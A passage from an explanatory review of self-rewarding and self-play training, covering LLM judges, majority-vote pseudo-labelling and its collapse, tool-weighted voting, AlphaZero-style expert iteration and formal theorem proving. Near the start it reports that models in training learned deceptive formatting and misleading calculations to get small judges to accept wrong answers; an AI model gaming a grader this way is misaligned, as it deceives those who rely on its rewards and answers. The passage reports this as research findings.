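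When Zhou had models from three families grade these errors and accepted an answer only if all three approved, 55% still passed. Because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%, it can overstate a model's accuracy by at most the model's error rate. Weak models therefore have the most room to gain reward without becoming more accurate. A model that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by up to 80 percentage points, compared with at most five for a model that is right 95% of the time.

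A larger judge can be harder to fool. In *RLSR* (2025), models in training quickly learned to use deceptive formatting and misleading calculations to get small judges to accept wrong answers. The same tricks did not work on GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. But with a stronger model as the judge, the loop no longer relies on the trained model's own judgment.

### A theory of confidence rather than correctness

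In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. Their theory replaces the written rubric with a simpler reward, the log-probability the model gives to its own answer. An answer scores well if the model was already likely to write it.

They measure the starting model by its *policy condition number*,

κ = the average over prompts of 1 ÷ (probability of the model's most likely answer).

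If the model gives its top answer a probability of 50% on every prompt, κ is 2. If that probability is 1%, κ is 100. Long answers can make κ very large, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 0.0027%, so κ is nearly 38,000.

A single update fails on a prompt, in their sense, if the updated model still gives its top answer a probability of 50% or less. They prove that for the hardest problems, the share of prompts on which any method fails is at least on the order of

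√(κ × log(number of candidate models) ÷ n),

where n is the number of training samples. A single update is therefore unreliable when n is not much larger than κ. This is a threshold that moves with the budget, much like the coverage limits on searching for a correct answer.

For T rounds, they prove an upper limit on the failure rate that is proportional to

(1 ÷ √n) × (1 ÷ √c + √κ ÷ (1 + √(n × c))^((T − 1)/2)),

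where κ describes the starting model and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ, and it shrinks exponentially with T. With n = 10,000, c = 1% and κ = 10,000, it would fall from 100 to 30, 9 and 3 over the first four rounds, while the first term stayed at 10. Fu and colleagues conclude that a poor start matters less and less.

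The definition of c undermines this conclusion because c also covers the starting model. If κ is 10,000, the starting model must give its top answer a probability of 0.01% or less on at least one prompt. Then c cannot be 1%, and the first term is at least 100 in every round. In general, κ cannot exceed 1 ÷ c, so the second term is never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the limit. The argument would work if c described only the later rounds, but it would require assuming that the model becomes reasonably confident on every prompt after the first update.

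Even with that repair, the theory would not rule out a competence threshold, because its measure of success doesn't depend on whether the model's top answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. Training on its own log-probabilities raises each probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the power is two, the right answer's share falls to 31%, then 16%, then 4% over three rounds. The model now gives its top answer, which is wrong, a probability of 96%, and this counts as success in the theory.

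## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

A model can also label its own training data without grading anything. It makes several attempts at a problem, a program extracts the final answers, and the majority answer becomes the label. Training rewards every attempt that ends in that answer. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but no answer key or rubric. Zuo and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). They trained models on the test problems themselves, which doesn't leak the true answers because the training never uses them. Self-rewarded training is a closely related method.

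Voting can find the right answer even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong attempts give different answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports how much this helped Qwen2.5-Math, a public mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Accuracy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 7.7% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
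| Majority of 16 attempts, no training | 19.2% | 49.4% | 65.0% |
| One attempt, after training by vote | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |

Majority voting roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy but used 37 times as many tokens per question. After training, a single attempt did about as well as the vote. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer is a form of sharpening, so it helps only if the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt.

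### The tipping point at one half

Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. It makes three attempts, and each attempt that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1. A rewarded right attempt pushes the model towards the right answer in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded wrong one pushes it the other way in proportion to p. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average push, which comes from four cases:

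| Right attempts | Probability | Push, averaged over the three attempts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 − p | p³(1 − p) |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) | 2p²(1 − p)² |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p | −2p²(1 − p)² |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | −p | −p(1 − p)³ |

The two middle rows cancel. The sum of the others is p(1 − p) × [p² − (1 − p)²], which simplifies to

average push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push acts on the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). It is zero at p = ½, positive above it and negative below it, so one half is a tipping point. At p = 0.6 the push is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. With a learning rate of 1 and no sampling noise, two models that start this close to each other separate quickly:

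| Start | After 1 update | After 10 updates | After 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 38.9% | 24.7% | 11.6% |

The factor 2p − 1 is the Youden's index of the vote, which is the rate at which it accepts right attempts minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The vote accepts a right attempt if at least one of the other two is also right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². It accepts a wrong attempt with probability 1 − p². At p = 0.6 it accepts 84% of right attempts and 64% of wrong ones, and at p = 0.4 it accepts 64% of right attempts and 84% of wrong ones. An answer key has the same index however weak the model is, but the vote's index is negative when the model is wrong more often than right.

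GRPO changes the size of the push but not the tipping point. With three attempts, it learns only from the groups that split two to one, but Ding shows that its average push is exactly √2 times the one above.

More attempts do not move the tipping point either. A model at p = 0.6 gets a correct majority 65% of the time with three attempts, about 87% with 31 and about 98% with 101. A model at p = 0.4 gets a wrong majority at the same rates. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error. Error from chance variation in the vote shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The other kind, which occurs when the model's most common answer is wrong, stays the same, and the model's own attempts generally give no way to detect it.

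### When there are many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common. A success rate of 20% is enough if no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of attempts, but 45% is too low if half of all attempts give the same wrong answer.

If training converges on each problem separately, the model always gives the answer it initially gave most often. Its accuracy then equals the share of problems on which that answer is right, which can be higher or lower than its initial success rate. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on half the problems and 10% of the time on the other half, where it usually makes the same mistake. Training would lower its average success rate from 52.5% to 50%. Liao and colleagues found a similar drop on Knights and Knaves puzzles with two characters, where rewarding agreement with the majority answer lowered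 a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%.

Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on five models and six tests, training on each test's own problems. All five models improved on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH. The table shows the two tests with the clearest failures. The second is the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in which most questions have ten options.

| Model | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after |
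|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.3% | collapsed | 43.5% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.8% | collapsed | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.4% | 3.3% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.1% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 8.0% | 15.2% | 55.2% | 65.9% |

On each test the weaker models failed to improve and the stronger ones gained, but the starting accuracy that separated them was about 2% on AIME 2025 and about 54% on MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts rarely agree, whereas MMLU-Pro's ten options make them agree more often. The Llama model started at only 40.3% on MATH, where answers are also free-form, and rose to 57.4%.

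Wrong majorities can't be the whole explanation for MMLU-Pro, though. Wang and colleagues also tested their own method, which makes gentler updates when a vote is close and retrains on earlier solutions if the model's answer to a problem changes after its attempts were once unanimous. All five models improved on MMLU-Pro with this method, including the smallest Qwen model, which rose from 39.5% to 45.3%. Under ordinary TTRL, the same model ended at 10.9%, about what it would score by always choosing the same letter. So its votes contained a usable signal, which ordinary TTRL destroyed during training.

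On AIME 2025, the two weakest models collapsed with every method tested, including the gentler one. Wang and colleagues tracked the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as it trained on the test's 30 problems. Its majority answers were almost never correct at any stage of training. The share of attempts that agreed with the majority, which determined the reward, still rose steadily towards 100%, while accuracy ended at zero.

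### Correcting votes with tools

Liao and colleagues added evidence from running code to the vote. A second model translates each attempt into a short Python program, a computer runs the program, and the attempt counts as verified if the output matches its answer. Verified attempts get several votes, usually five, and the rest get one.

Suppose 10 of 40 attempts are right and the other 30 share a wrong answer. If 8 of the right attempts and 2 of the wrong ones pass the check, and each attempt that passes counts as 5 votes, the right answer gets 2 + 8 × 5 = 42 votes and the wrong answer gets 28 + 2 × 5 = 38. The right answer wins although only a quarter of the attempts reached it.

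With this change, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model rose to 20.8% on AIME 2024, rather than 15.8%. Weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Most differences were only one to three points, and five points on a 30-problem test is only one and a half problems, so the consistency across combinations is better evidence than any single result.

The checking model had 1.5 billion parameters and scored only 1.7% on AIME itself, so it was not passing on better answers of its own. Without running any code, it raised the result to 18.3%. When the model in training did its own checking, the result was 16.7%. The checks were right only about 73% of the time, which may be why discarding all unverified attempts worked less well than giving verified ones extra weight. A checking model with 0.5 billion parameters made the labels less stable than plain voting did.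 The tool therefore lowers the competence threshold for the model in training, but the checker has to meet a smaller threshold of its own.

The gain was largest on the Knights and Knaves puzzles, where a logic solver checked the answers. Accuracy rose to 78.5% instead of falling to 48.6%.

### Convergence on the initial majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that training by vote converges on the model's initial majority (most common) answer. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If each round maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the previous round's model, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a majority answer that starts at 30% goes to 46%, 63% and 77%, whether or not it is correct.

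The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises in every round, and concludes that the share approaches 100%. This conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption, which is doubtful when a vote is close. A model at p = 0.4 that makes three attempts gets its less likely answer as the majority 35% of the time. He and colleagues say that the assumption holds with enough attempts, and they report tests that support it.

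Real runs are also slower than the theorem's rate suggests, because they take one small step per round. By Ding's formula, at a learning rate of 1, going from 60% to 90% takes about 23 updates, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 100 more.

According to the theorem, solutions that reach the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to each other. If a third of them contain faulty reasoning at the start, a third still do at the end. So in theory, training by vote does not gradually remove faulty steps the way STaR can.

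He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 25 MATH problems, one at a time. They rewarded high-probability answers instead of using a vote, which is a related way of sharpening. After 100 passes over each problem, the model's most likely answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

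### Gains that turn into losses

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of its attempts, and tested it on AIME and AMC. At first it matched or beat a model trained with true answers. With further training, its attempts agreed with each other more and more, but the share of correct rewards and the test scores fell.

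Nearly every run eventually got worse. Varying the sampling temperature, the number of attempts, the size of each update batch and the penalty for drifting from the starting model mainly changed when this happened. In a longer run that combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data. Other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed, some because the model gave very short answers and others because it repeated text.

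Whether models collapsed depended on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 steps with 32 problems per step, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, whereas those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems three times with different random seeds and got the same result. Models trained on 32 problems practised each one 600 times, compared with about 37 times for those trained on 512, so heavy repetition did not cause the collapse.

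He and colleagues suggest that training on a few problems changes the model's behaviour on those problems without changing it much in general. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. They also trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, as in TTRL, and accuracy rose on both that test and AIME 2024 and did not fall later.

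### Training on wrong answers

Training on a small set of problems can help even when the majority answers are wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems for which the most common answer among 64 attempts was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training used votes among only eight attempts, so the majority answer was correct for one or two problems in the first steps. After 100 steps it was correct for none, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

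Their explanation is that becoming more confident on one problem also makes the model more confident on others, where its most likely answer may be right. In a related test, they trained the model on each of six problems for which the highest-reward attempts were mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. The same two had also done so in the test of 25, so the model already favoured the correct answers to them.

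The explanation is plausible, but the gains might not depend on the votes. In the work on imperfect checkers, random rewards substantially raised another Qwen model's scores. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show whether the wrong majorities contributed anything.

The collapse on AIME 2025 is compatible with these gains, even though that test has only 30 problems. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the problems the model trained on, and He and colleagues' model also ended up with no correct majorities on its training problems. A small training set seems to limit the damage to the model's other abilities, but it does not protect accuracy on the training problems. TTRL trains on exactly the problems it has to solve, so a small training set does not help it if the initial majorities are wrong.

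### Why problems trained together can converge on one answer

The single-problem theory predicts that a model settles on a preferred answer for each problem separately. But in some collapsed runs, the model gives the same answer to every problem, as Shafayat and colleagues found with self-rewarded training. Ding explains this by treating the problems as connected through shared parameters.

In his model there are N problems with two possible answers each, say yes and no. The log-odds of yes on problem i are

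z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the connection. In a language model, v could stand for a general preference for short answers or for a certain number. Half of the problems start out leaning towards yes and half towards no, so at first their pushes on v cancel.

A small random shift in v soon upsets the balance, for example by making yes slightly more likely on every problem. The effect depends on the model's confidence, because the push p(1 − p)(2p − 1) grows with confidence until the preferred answer reaches a probability of about 79%, and then shrinks.

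- If the model is less sure than that, the problems leaning towards yes become surer and push v harder towards yes. The problems leaning towards no become less sure and push back less, so the shift grows.
- If the model is surer than that on every problem, the problems leaning towards yes push less and those leaning towards no push back more. The shift dies out.

Training also makes the model more confident in its answer to each problem, so the outcome depends on whether it settles on those answers before the shared shift overturns them. The parameter u_i moves only when a training batch includes problem i, so it gets 1/N of the training, while every problem in every batch pushes the shared parameter. Doubling the number of problems therefore doubles the time the model needs to settle on each answer, but the shared shift grows as fast as before. With enough problems, the shift overturns the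 model's answers on the weaker half before they have settled.

Ding's estimate of the critical number of problems is

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × ln(F* ÷ F(a))),

where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, F(a) is the push at the starting confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Halving λ makes the critical number about four times as large. Batch size matters much less, since it affects only δ, which enters through a logarithm.

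Simulations with λ = 0.1 gave these critical numbers:

| Initial probability of each problem's preferred answer | Problems at which half of the runs collapse |
|---|---|
| 54% | 189 |
| 62% | 536 |
| 75% | 8,740 |
| above 79% | no collapse at any size tested |

The majority answer was right on 80% of problems at the start of every simulation. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is what a model scores by always giving the same answer. Models that started above 79% confidence did not change any of their answers, even when Ding trained them up to ten times as long. But collapse still occurred, at about 14,700 problems, when a model started at 88% confidence on most problems and 57% on the other 30%.

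It is therefore not enough for the majority to be right on most problems. The model must also be fairly sure of its answers or train on few enough problems. This matches the pattern He and colleagues found, in which training was stable on 128 problems and collapsed on 512. The figure of 536 is close to their range, but this means little because Ding chose λ and the starting confidence instead of measuring them in a language model. The boundary also shifts between real runs. Wang and colleagues trained five models on 500 MATH problems for 40 passes, and all five improved, even though they had about as much practice per problem as in the 512-problem runs that collapsed. Confidence could explain the difference, but nobody has measured it.

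Ding's model also allows for the benefit that He and colleagues saw on problems outside the training set. If growing more confident on one problem makes the trained model more confident on others, its answers to all the problems settle faster. When this effect was strong enough in the simulations, no run with up to 32,768 problems collapsed.

### A test in a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory in small Transformers, the type of neural network that language models use. Given six digits, each network had to decide whether the sum of the first three was greater than the sum of the last three. Ding trained the networks briefly with true answers, until they were right 82% to 92% of the time, and then trained them by vote with three attempts per problem.

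The predictions about the shared parameter held. An ordinary network collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. In one set of experiments, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. In a typical collapse, accuracy fell from 82% to 50%, even though the starting model was far above the single-problem tipping point. Raising the temperature, which makes the model less certain, made collapse more common.

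Ding also built a network that could not favour one answer on all inputs, because swapping the two halves of an input always reversed its preference, just as it reverses the correct answer. None of 168 runs with this network collapsed. When he added a shared parameter with enough influence, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse, at least in a network this small.

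Confidence did not always protect ordinary networks from collapse. For one fairly confident network, the theory predicted that a shared shift would barely grow, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Predictions from the starting networks ranked the runs well by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. They matched the usual outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have matched it in 73%. One reason for the errors is that training changes how strongly problems influence each other, which the theory treats as fixed. But this did not explain the errors for the ordinary networks.

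Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch, which worked in the simulations but also failed to protect accuracy in the network. With a strong enough bonus, none of 24 runs converged on one answer, compared with 7 of 8 without it. But accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned an arbitrary rule that gave both answers equally often. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, which have many more shared directions that such a rule could follow.

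### Using the collapse to choose a base model

Base models differ greatly in how long their rewards stay accurate under this training. When He and colleagues trained several models on the 17,000 problems and tracked the share of correct rewards, model size was a poor predictor of how long that share held up. It collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but not until about step 200 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout.

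He and colleagues propose using this difference to predict how much a base model would gain from reinforcement learning with an answer key. Their *model collapse step* is the point in training by vote when the share of correct rewards falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the usual measure, which is how much more often a model solves a problem in 256 attempts than in one.

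The test also takes less compute than training every candidate. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models took between 14 and 195 steps, 662 in total. He and colleagues estimate that this used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with the answer key. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same.

They add that the test needs no true answers. But calculating the share of correct rewards requires comparing the votes with the true answers, so a developer without those answers would need some other sign of collapse. With those answers, the test still saves most of the computation, but seven models and one 30-problem competition are limited evidence for choosing between candidates that collapse at similar steps.

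## Self-play in games and expert iteration in theorem proving

Training by majority vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, because the error can't be detected from the model's own attempts. When two copies of a model play a game against each other, the model still produces all the data, but the rules determine which copy won. Programs trained this way went from random moves to superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), so self-play in these games had almost no competence threshold. In complicated video games, self-play has needed help from human knowledge, and in theorem proving, expert iteration needs a model that can already prove some theorems.

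### A search that teaches the network

Most of the board-game programs combine self-play with search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call this combination *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They tested it on Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

The "expert" is a tree search. It plays many simulated games from the current position, spends more of them on moves that have done well so far, and then makes the move it explored most. The "apprentice" is a neural network that proposes a move immediately, without looking ahead. One round has four steps:

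1. The network plays against itself, which produces a varied set of positions.
2. The search studies each position and records how it divided its simulations among the possible moves.
3. Training makes the network reproduce those proportions.
4. The search uses the new network to decide which moves to try first, so it plays better in the next round.

In step 4, the search adds a bonus to its score for each move, equal to

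100 × (network's probability for the move) ÷ (simulations of that move so far + 1).

If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, the move starts with a bonus of 10, which falls to 0.1 after 99 simulations. The rest of the score is mostly the move's win rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The network's probability therefore dominates the score at first and matters less as results come in, so a bad suggestion wastes some simulations but doesn't determine which move is chosen.

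The first expert in Hex was a search that used no network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each simulated game with random moves. A network trained to copy this search won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search, while doubling the original search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. In later rounds, the networks comfortably beat the searches used to train the early ones. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

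According to Anthony and colleagues, how much better the search plays than the network and how closely the new network can match the search limit the gain in a round. Song and colleagues explain language models in the same way, with the gain from filtering in place of the gain from search.

A search can improve on random play using only the rules of the game. Suppose a position has two legal moves, and random play wins 52% of the time after one and 48% after the other. If the search simulates each move 5,000 times, the standard error of the difference is one percentage point, so the search will almost always pick the better move. A random player picks it half the time. A network trained to copy the search therefore plays better than random, and the next search uses that network.

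### Go, chess and shogi from random play

AlphaGo Zero, from the company DeepMind, applied this idea to Go on a much larger scale. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop as follows:

1. A network with random weights takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a value, v, which predicts the result.
2. In every position of a self-play game, the search runs 1,600 simulations. At each point it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found after that move and U = c × P × √(all visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move). P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant.
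3. For the first 30 moves, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and after that it plays the most visited one. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try any move.
4. When the game ends, the rules score it as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program stores every position with the search's proportions, π, and the result, z.
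5. Training lowers (z − v)² − Σ π × log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where p is the network's probability for each move. The first term teaches the network to predict winners and the second to copy the search.
6. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. The best network plays the next 25,000 training games.

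AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, or more than a trillion simulations if a game lasts roughly 150 moves. After three hours it played like a human beginner and focused on capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

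A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it. Elo is a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Taken literally, a lead of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to 1. So even after 40 days, the network could still learn a great deal from training on the search's results. The gains from a language model's self-grading fade much sooner, probably because the model has only its own knowledge to use, while the search gets new information by applying the rules several moves ahead.

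AlphaZero is a more general version. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same settings for three games, again starting from random weights. They dropped the 400-game test and always played with the latest network.

| Game | Training games | Total training time | Strong program overtaken | Time needed to overtake it |
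|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours |

The times are short because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. In 100-game matches, the finished program lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

### Why two weak players still learn

In self-play, a model faces an opponent of equal skill, so in a game without draws it wins about half the time, however weak it is. The chance that either side wins all 16 games in a group is 1 in 32,768. When answers are instead graded against a key, a weak model may get too few groups with any correct answers to start improving.

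Self-play works only because the opponent stays matched to the learner. A beginner would hardly ever see a win against a fixed opponent that wins 999 games in 1,000. If the fixed opponent were weak, the beginner would soon win every game and stop learning. A copy of the learner improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay close.

The rules also score every finished game correctly, so Youden's index is 1 and remains 1 however strong the players become. AlphaGo Zero evaluates unfinished positions with its own network. These evaluations are worthless when the weights are random, but training keeps correcting them against the results of finished games.

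Draws weaken the signal somewhat. AlphaZero counted chess and shogi games that ran too long as draws, and players who move at random seldom manage a checkmate, so many early chess games were probably drawn. Even if 90% were, about 81% of groups of 16 games would contain a decisive one. The remaining threshold is mainly the number of games that can be played, because weak players need many games to find out which moves are slightly better.

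### Games where self-play needs help

The argument guarantees that a game produces a signal, but not that following the signal leads to better play. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules are perfect and the opponents are matched, yet players who each learn to beat the previous one go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, has this problem and a worse one. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Each decision offers about 10²⁶ possible actions, and a game takes thousands of decisions. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so training discourages aircraft long before the program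 could learn to use them well. Training suppressed the rarely used hammer in much the same way in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

AlphaStar overcame this by using human games. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept it close to the imitation policy, and it received extra rewards for following strategies sampled from the recordings. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of the human games helped in smaller runs on one map. On their Elo scale, a program that never acts scores 0.

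| Version of AlphaStar | Elo |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The program that learned from scratch scored below the weakest opponent built into the game, which scores 418. These runs were limited to 10 billion steps, and a longer one might have done better. Still, games between two weak StarCraft players probably provide little useful training signal, because a player loses only when all its buildings are gone, and a random player can hardly destroy a base.

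The table also shows that a good start was not enough, since reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points without the penalty that kept human strategies in play. This suggests that a model can fall back below the threshold after passing it, because without the penalty AlphaStar would have lost useful behaviour that it already had.

To deal with strategies that beat one another in a circle, AlphaStar also trained against a league of its own earlier versions and of programs that specialise in finding its weaknesses. Plain self-play produced almost the same Elo (1,519), but the program could no longer beat some of its predecessors. Its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept training against older opponents.

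OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that a game takes about 20,000 decisions, so a single win or loss gives very little information about any one of them. They added rewards for events such as kills and gathering resources, and subtracted the other team's rewards so that a team gained only by doing better than its opponent. Two unskilled teams can then learn that collecting gold is useful long before either can win deliberately.

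Team members used their own knowledge of the game to write these rewards, which Berner and colleagues call important for successful training. The team also wrote fixed rules for things such as the order of item purchases. The latest version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. After ten months, the system beat the reigning world champions two games to none. Human knowledge therefore lowered the threshold in both video games, through recorded play in StarCraft and partial credit in Dota.

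### Theorem proving: a perfect checker and no opponent

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It judges proofs as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner. One of two Go players always wins, even if both play at random, but a theorem doesn't become easier when the prover is weak, so a random prover fails.

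Suppose a proof has six steps, and at each point one suggestion in 50 is right. A prover that guesses at random will find the proof about once in 16 billion attempts. A model that has learned to suggest the right step 30% of the time will find it about once in 1,400. Search improves both rates, because the proof assistant rejects invalid steps immediately. But a valid step can still fail to lead to a proof, and random continuations provide little information about which steps will succeed. They are more informative in Hex, where every random continuation ends with a winner.

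Provers have therefore started from models that had already learned from human text and proofs. GPT-f, a language model from OpenAI, suggested proof steps for Metamath, a formal system with a large library of human-written proofs to learn from. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) reports the best results on that library at the time. It attributes them to both pretraining and the repeated training of a value function, which estimates how promising an unfinished proof is so the search can abandon bad lines early.

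*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) extended this work to expert iteration in Lean. The model searches for proofs, trains on those that Lean accepts, and searches again. With the same total computation, this did better than proof search alone with a fixed model. The target was miniF2F, a set of 488 formal statements of competition problems, half for validation and half for testing. Formal libraries contain extremely few such problems, so the model had few human proofs of them to learn from.

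To supply easier material, the researchers wrote a program that generates inequalities of varying difficulty and compiled a set of formal problem statements by hand. The statements don't need to come with proofs, since Lean can check any proof the model finds. In the earlier example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time will prove a two-step statement in 9% of attempts, so it has successes to learn from. If training on these raises the figure to 50% per step, its success rate on six-step proofs rises from 0.07% to 1.6%. Similarly, the model solved harder generated inequalities as it improved. A range of difficulty thus partly fills the role of a matched opponent in a game, provided that the model can prove the easiest statements.

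AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, used a far larger supply of 80 million training statements, created by automatically translating mathematical statements into formal language (Nature Asia, 2025). *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from a pretrained language model and uses reinforcement learning to teach it to prove the statements. Translation errors do limited harm because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a valid proof, and the model can learn from it.

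Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, for a score equivalent to a silver medal. Nature Asia reports that the system remains limited on some other kinds of difficult problems. The contest result provides little evidence about the competence threshold because AlphaProof had both a pretrained model and an enormous set of statements, and their effects can't be separated from this result alone.

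### Self-play with language models

A language model answering ordinary questions has no opponent. If it solves a maths problem in 1% of its attempts, two attempts will both be wrong 98% of the time, and comparing them produces no winner unless a judge can tell which wrong answer is better.

A language model can, however, play actual games in text. SPIRAL (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model against a copy of itself on simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a miniature form of poker. SPIRAL reports that the model also improved on mathematics tests, although the training used only games.

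The model first has to produce legal moves, which small models often fail to do. If an illegal move loses the game, these failures still provide a training signal. Suppose each player makes an illegal move on half its turns, and no game lasts long enough to end in any other way. The first player then loses two games in three, because it has the first chance to make a mistake. Whether the model moves first or second, it still wins some games and loses others, so training can teach it to follow the rules, and it can learn strategy later. The threshold for improving at the game should therefore be low.

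The threshold for improving at mathematics is separate, because winning at poker rewards only skills that help in poker. Any reasoning habits that poker shares with maths will carry over, but the game's outcome doesn't measure whether they do. The self-play argument therefore covers only SPIRAL's gains at games. Its gains in maths depend on what the model learned before the loop, and better play at a game is weak evidence about them.

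SPIN (2024) uses the term self-play more loosely. It starts with prompts that have human-written answers, and the current model writes its own answer to each prompt. Training uses the preference loss from the self-rewarding loop, with the human answer always as the preferred one, whatever the model wrote. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round, so its "opponent" is the previous version of itself.

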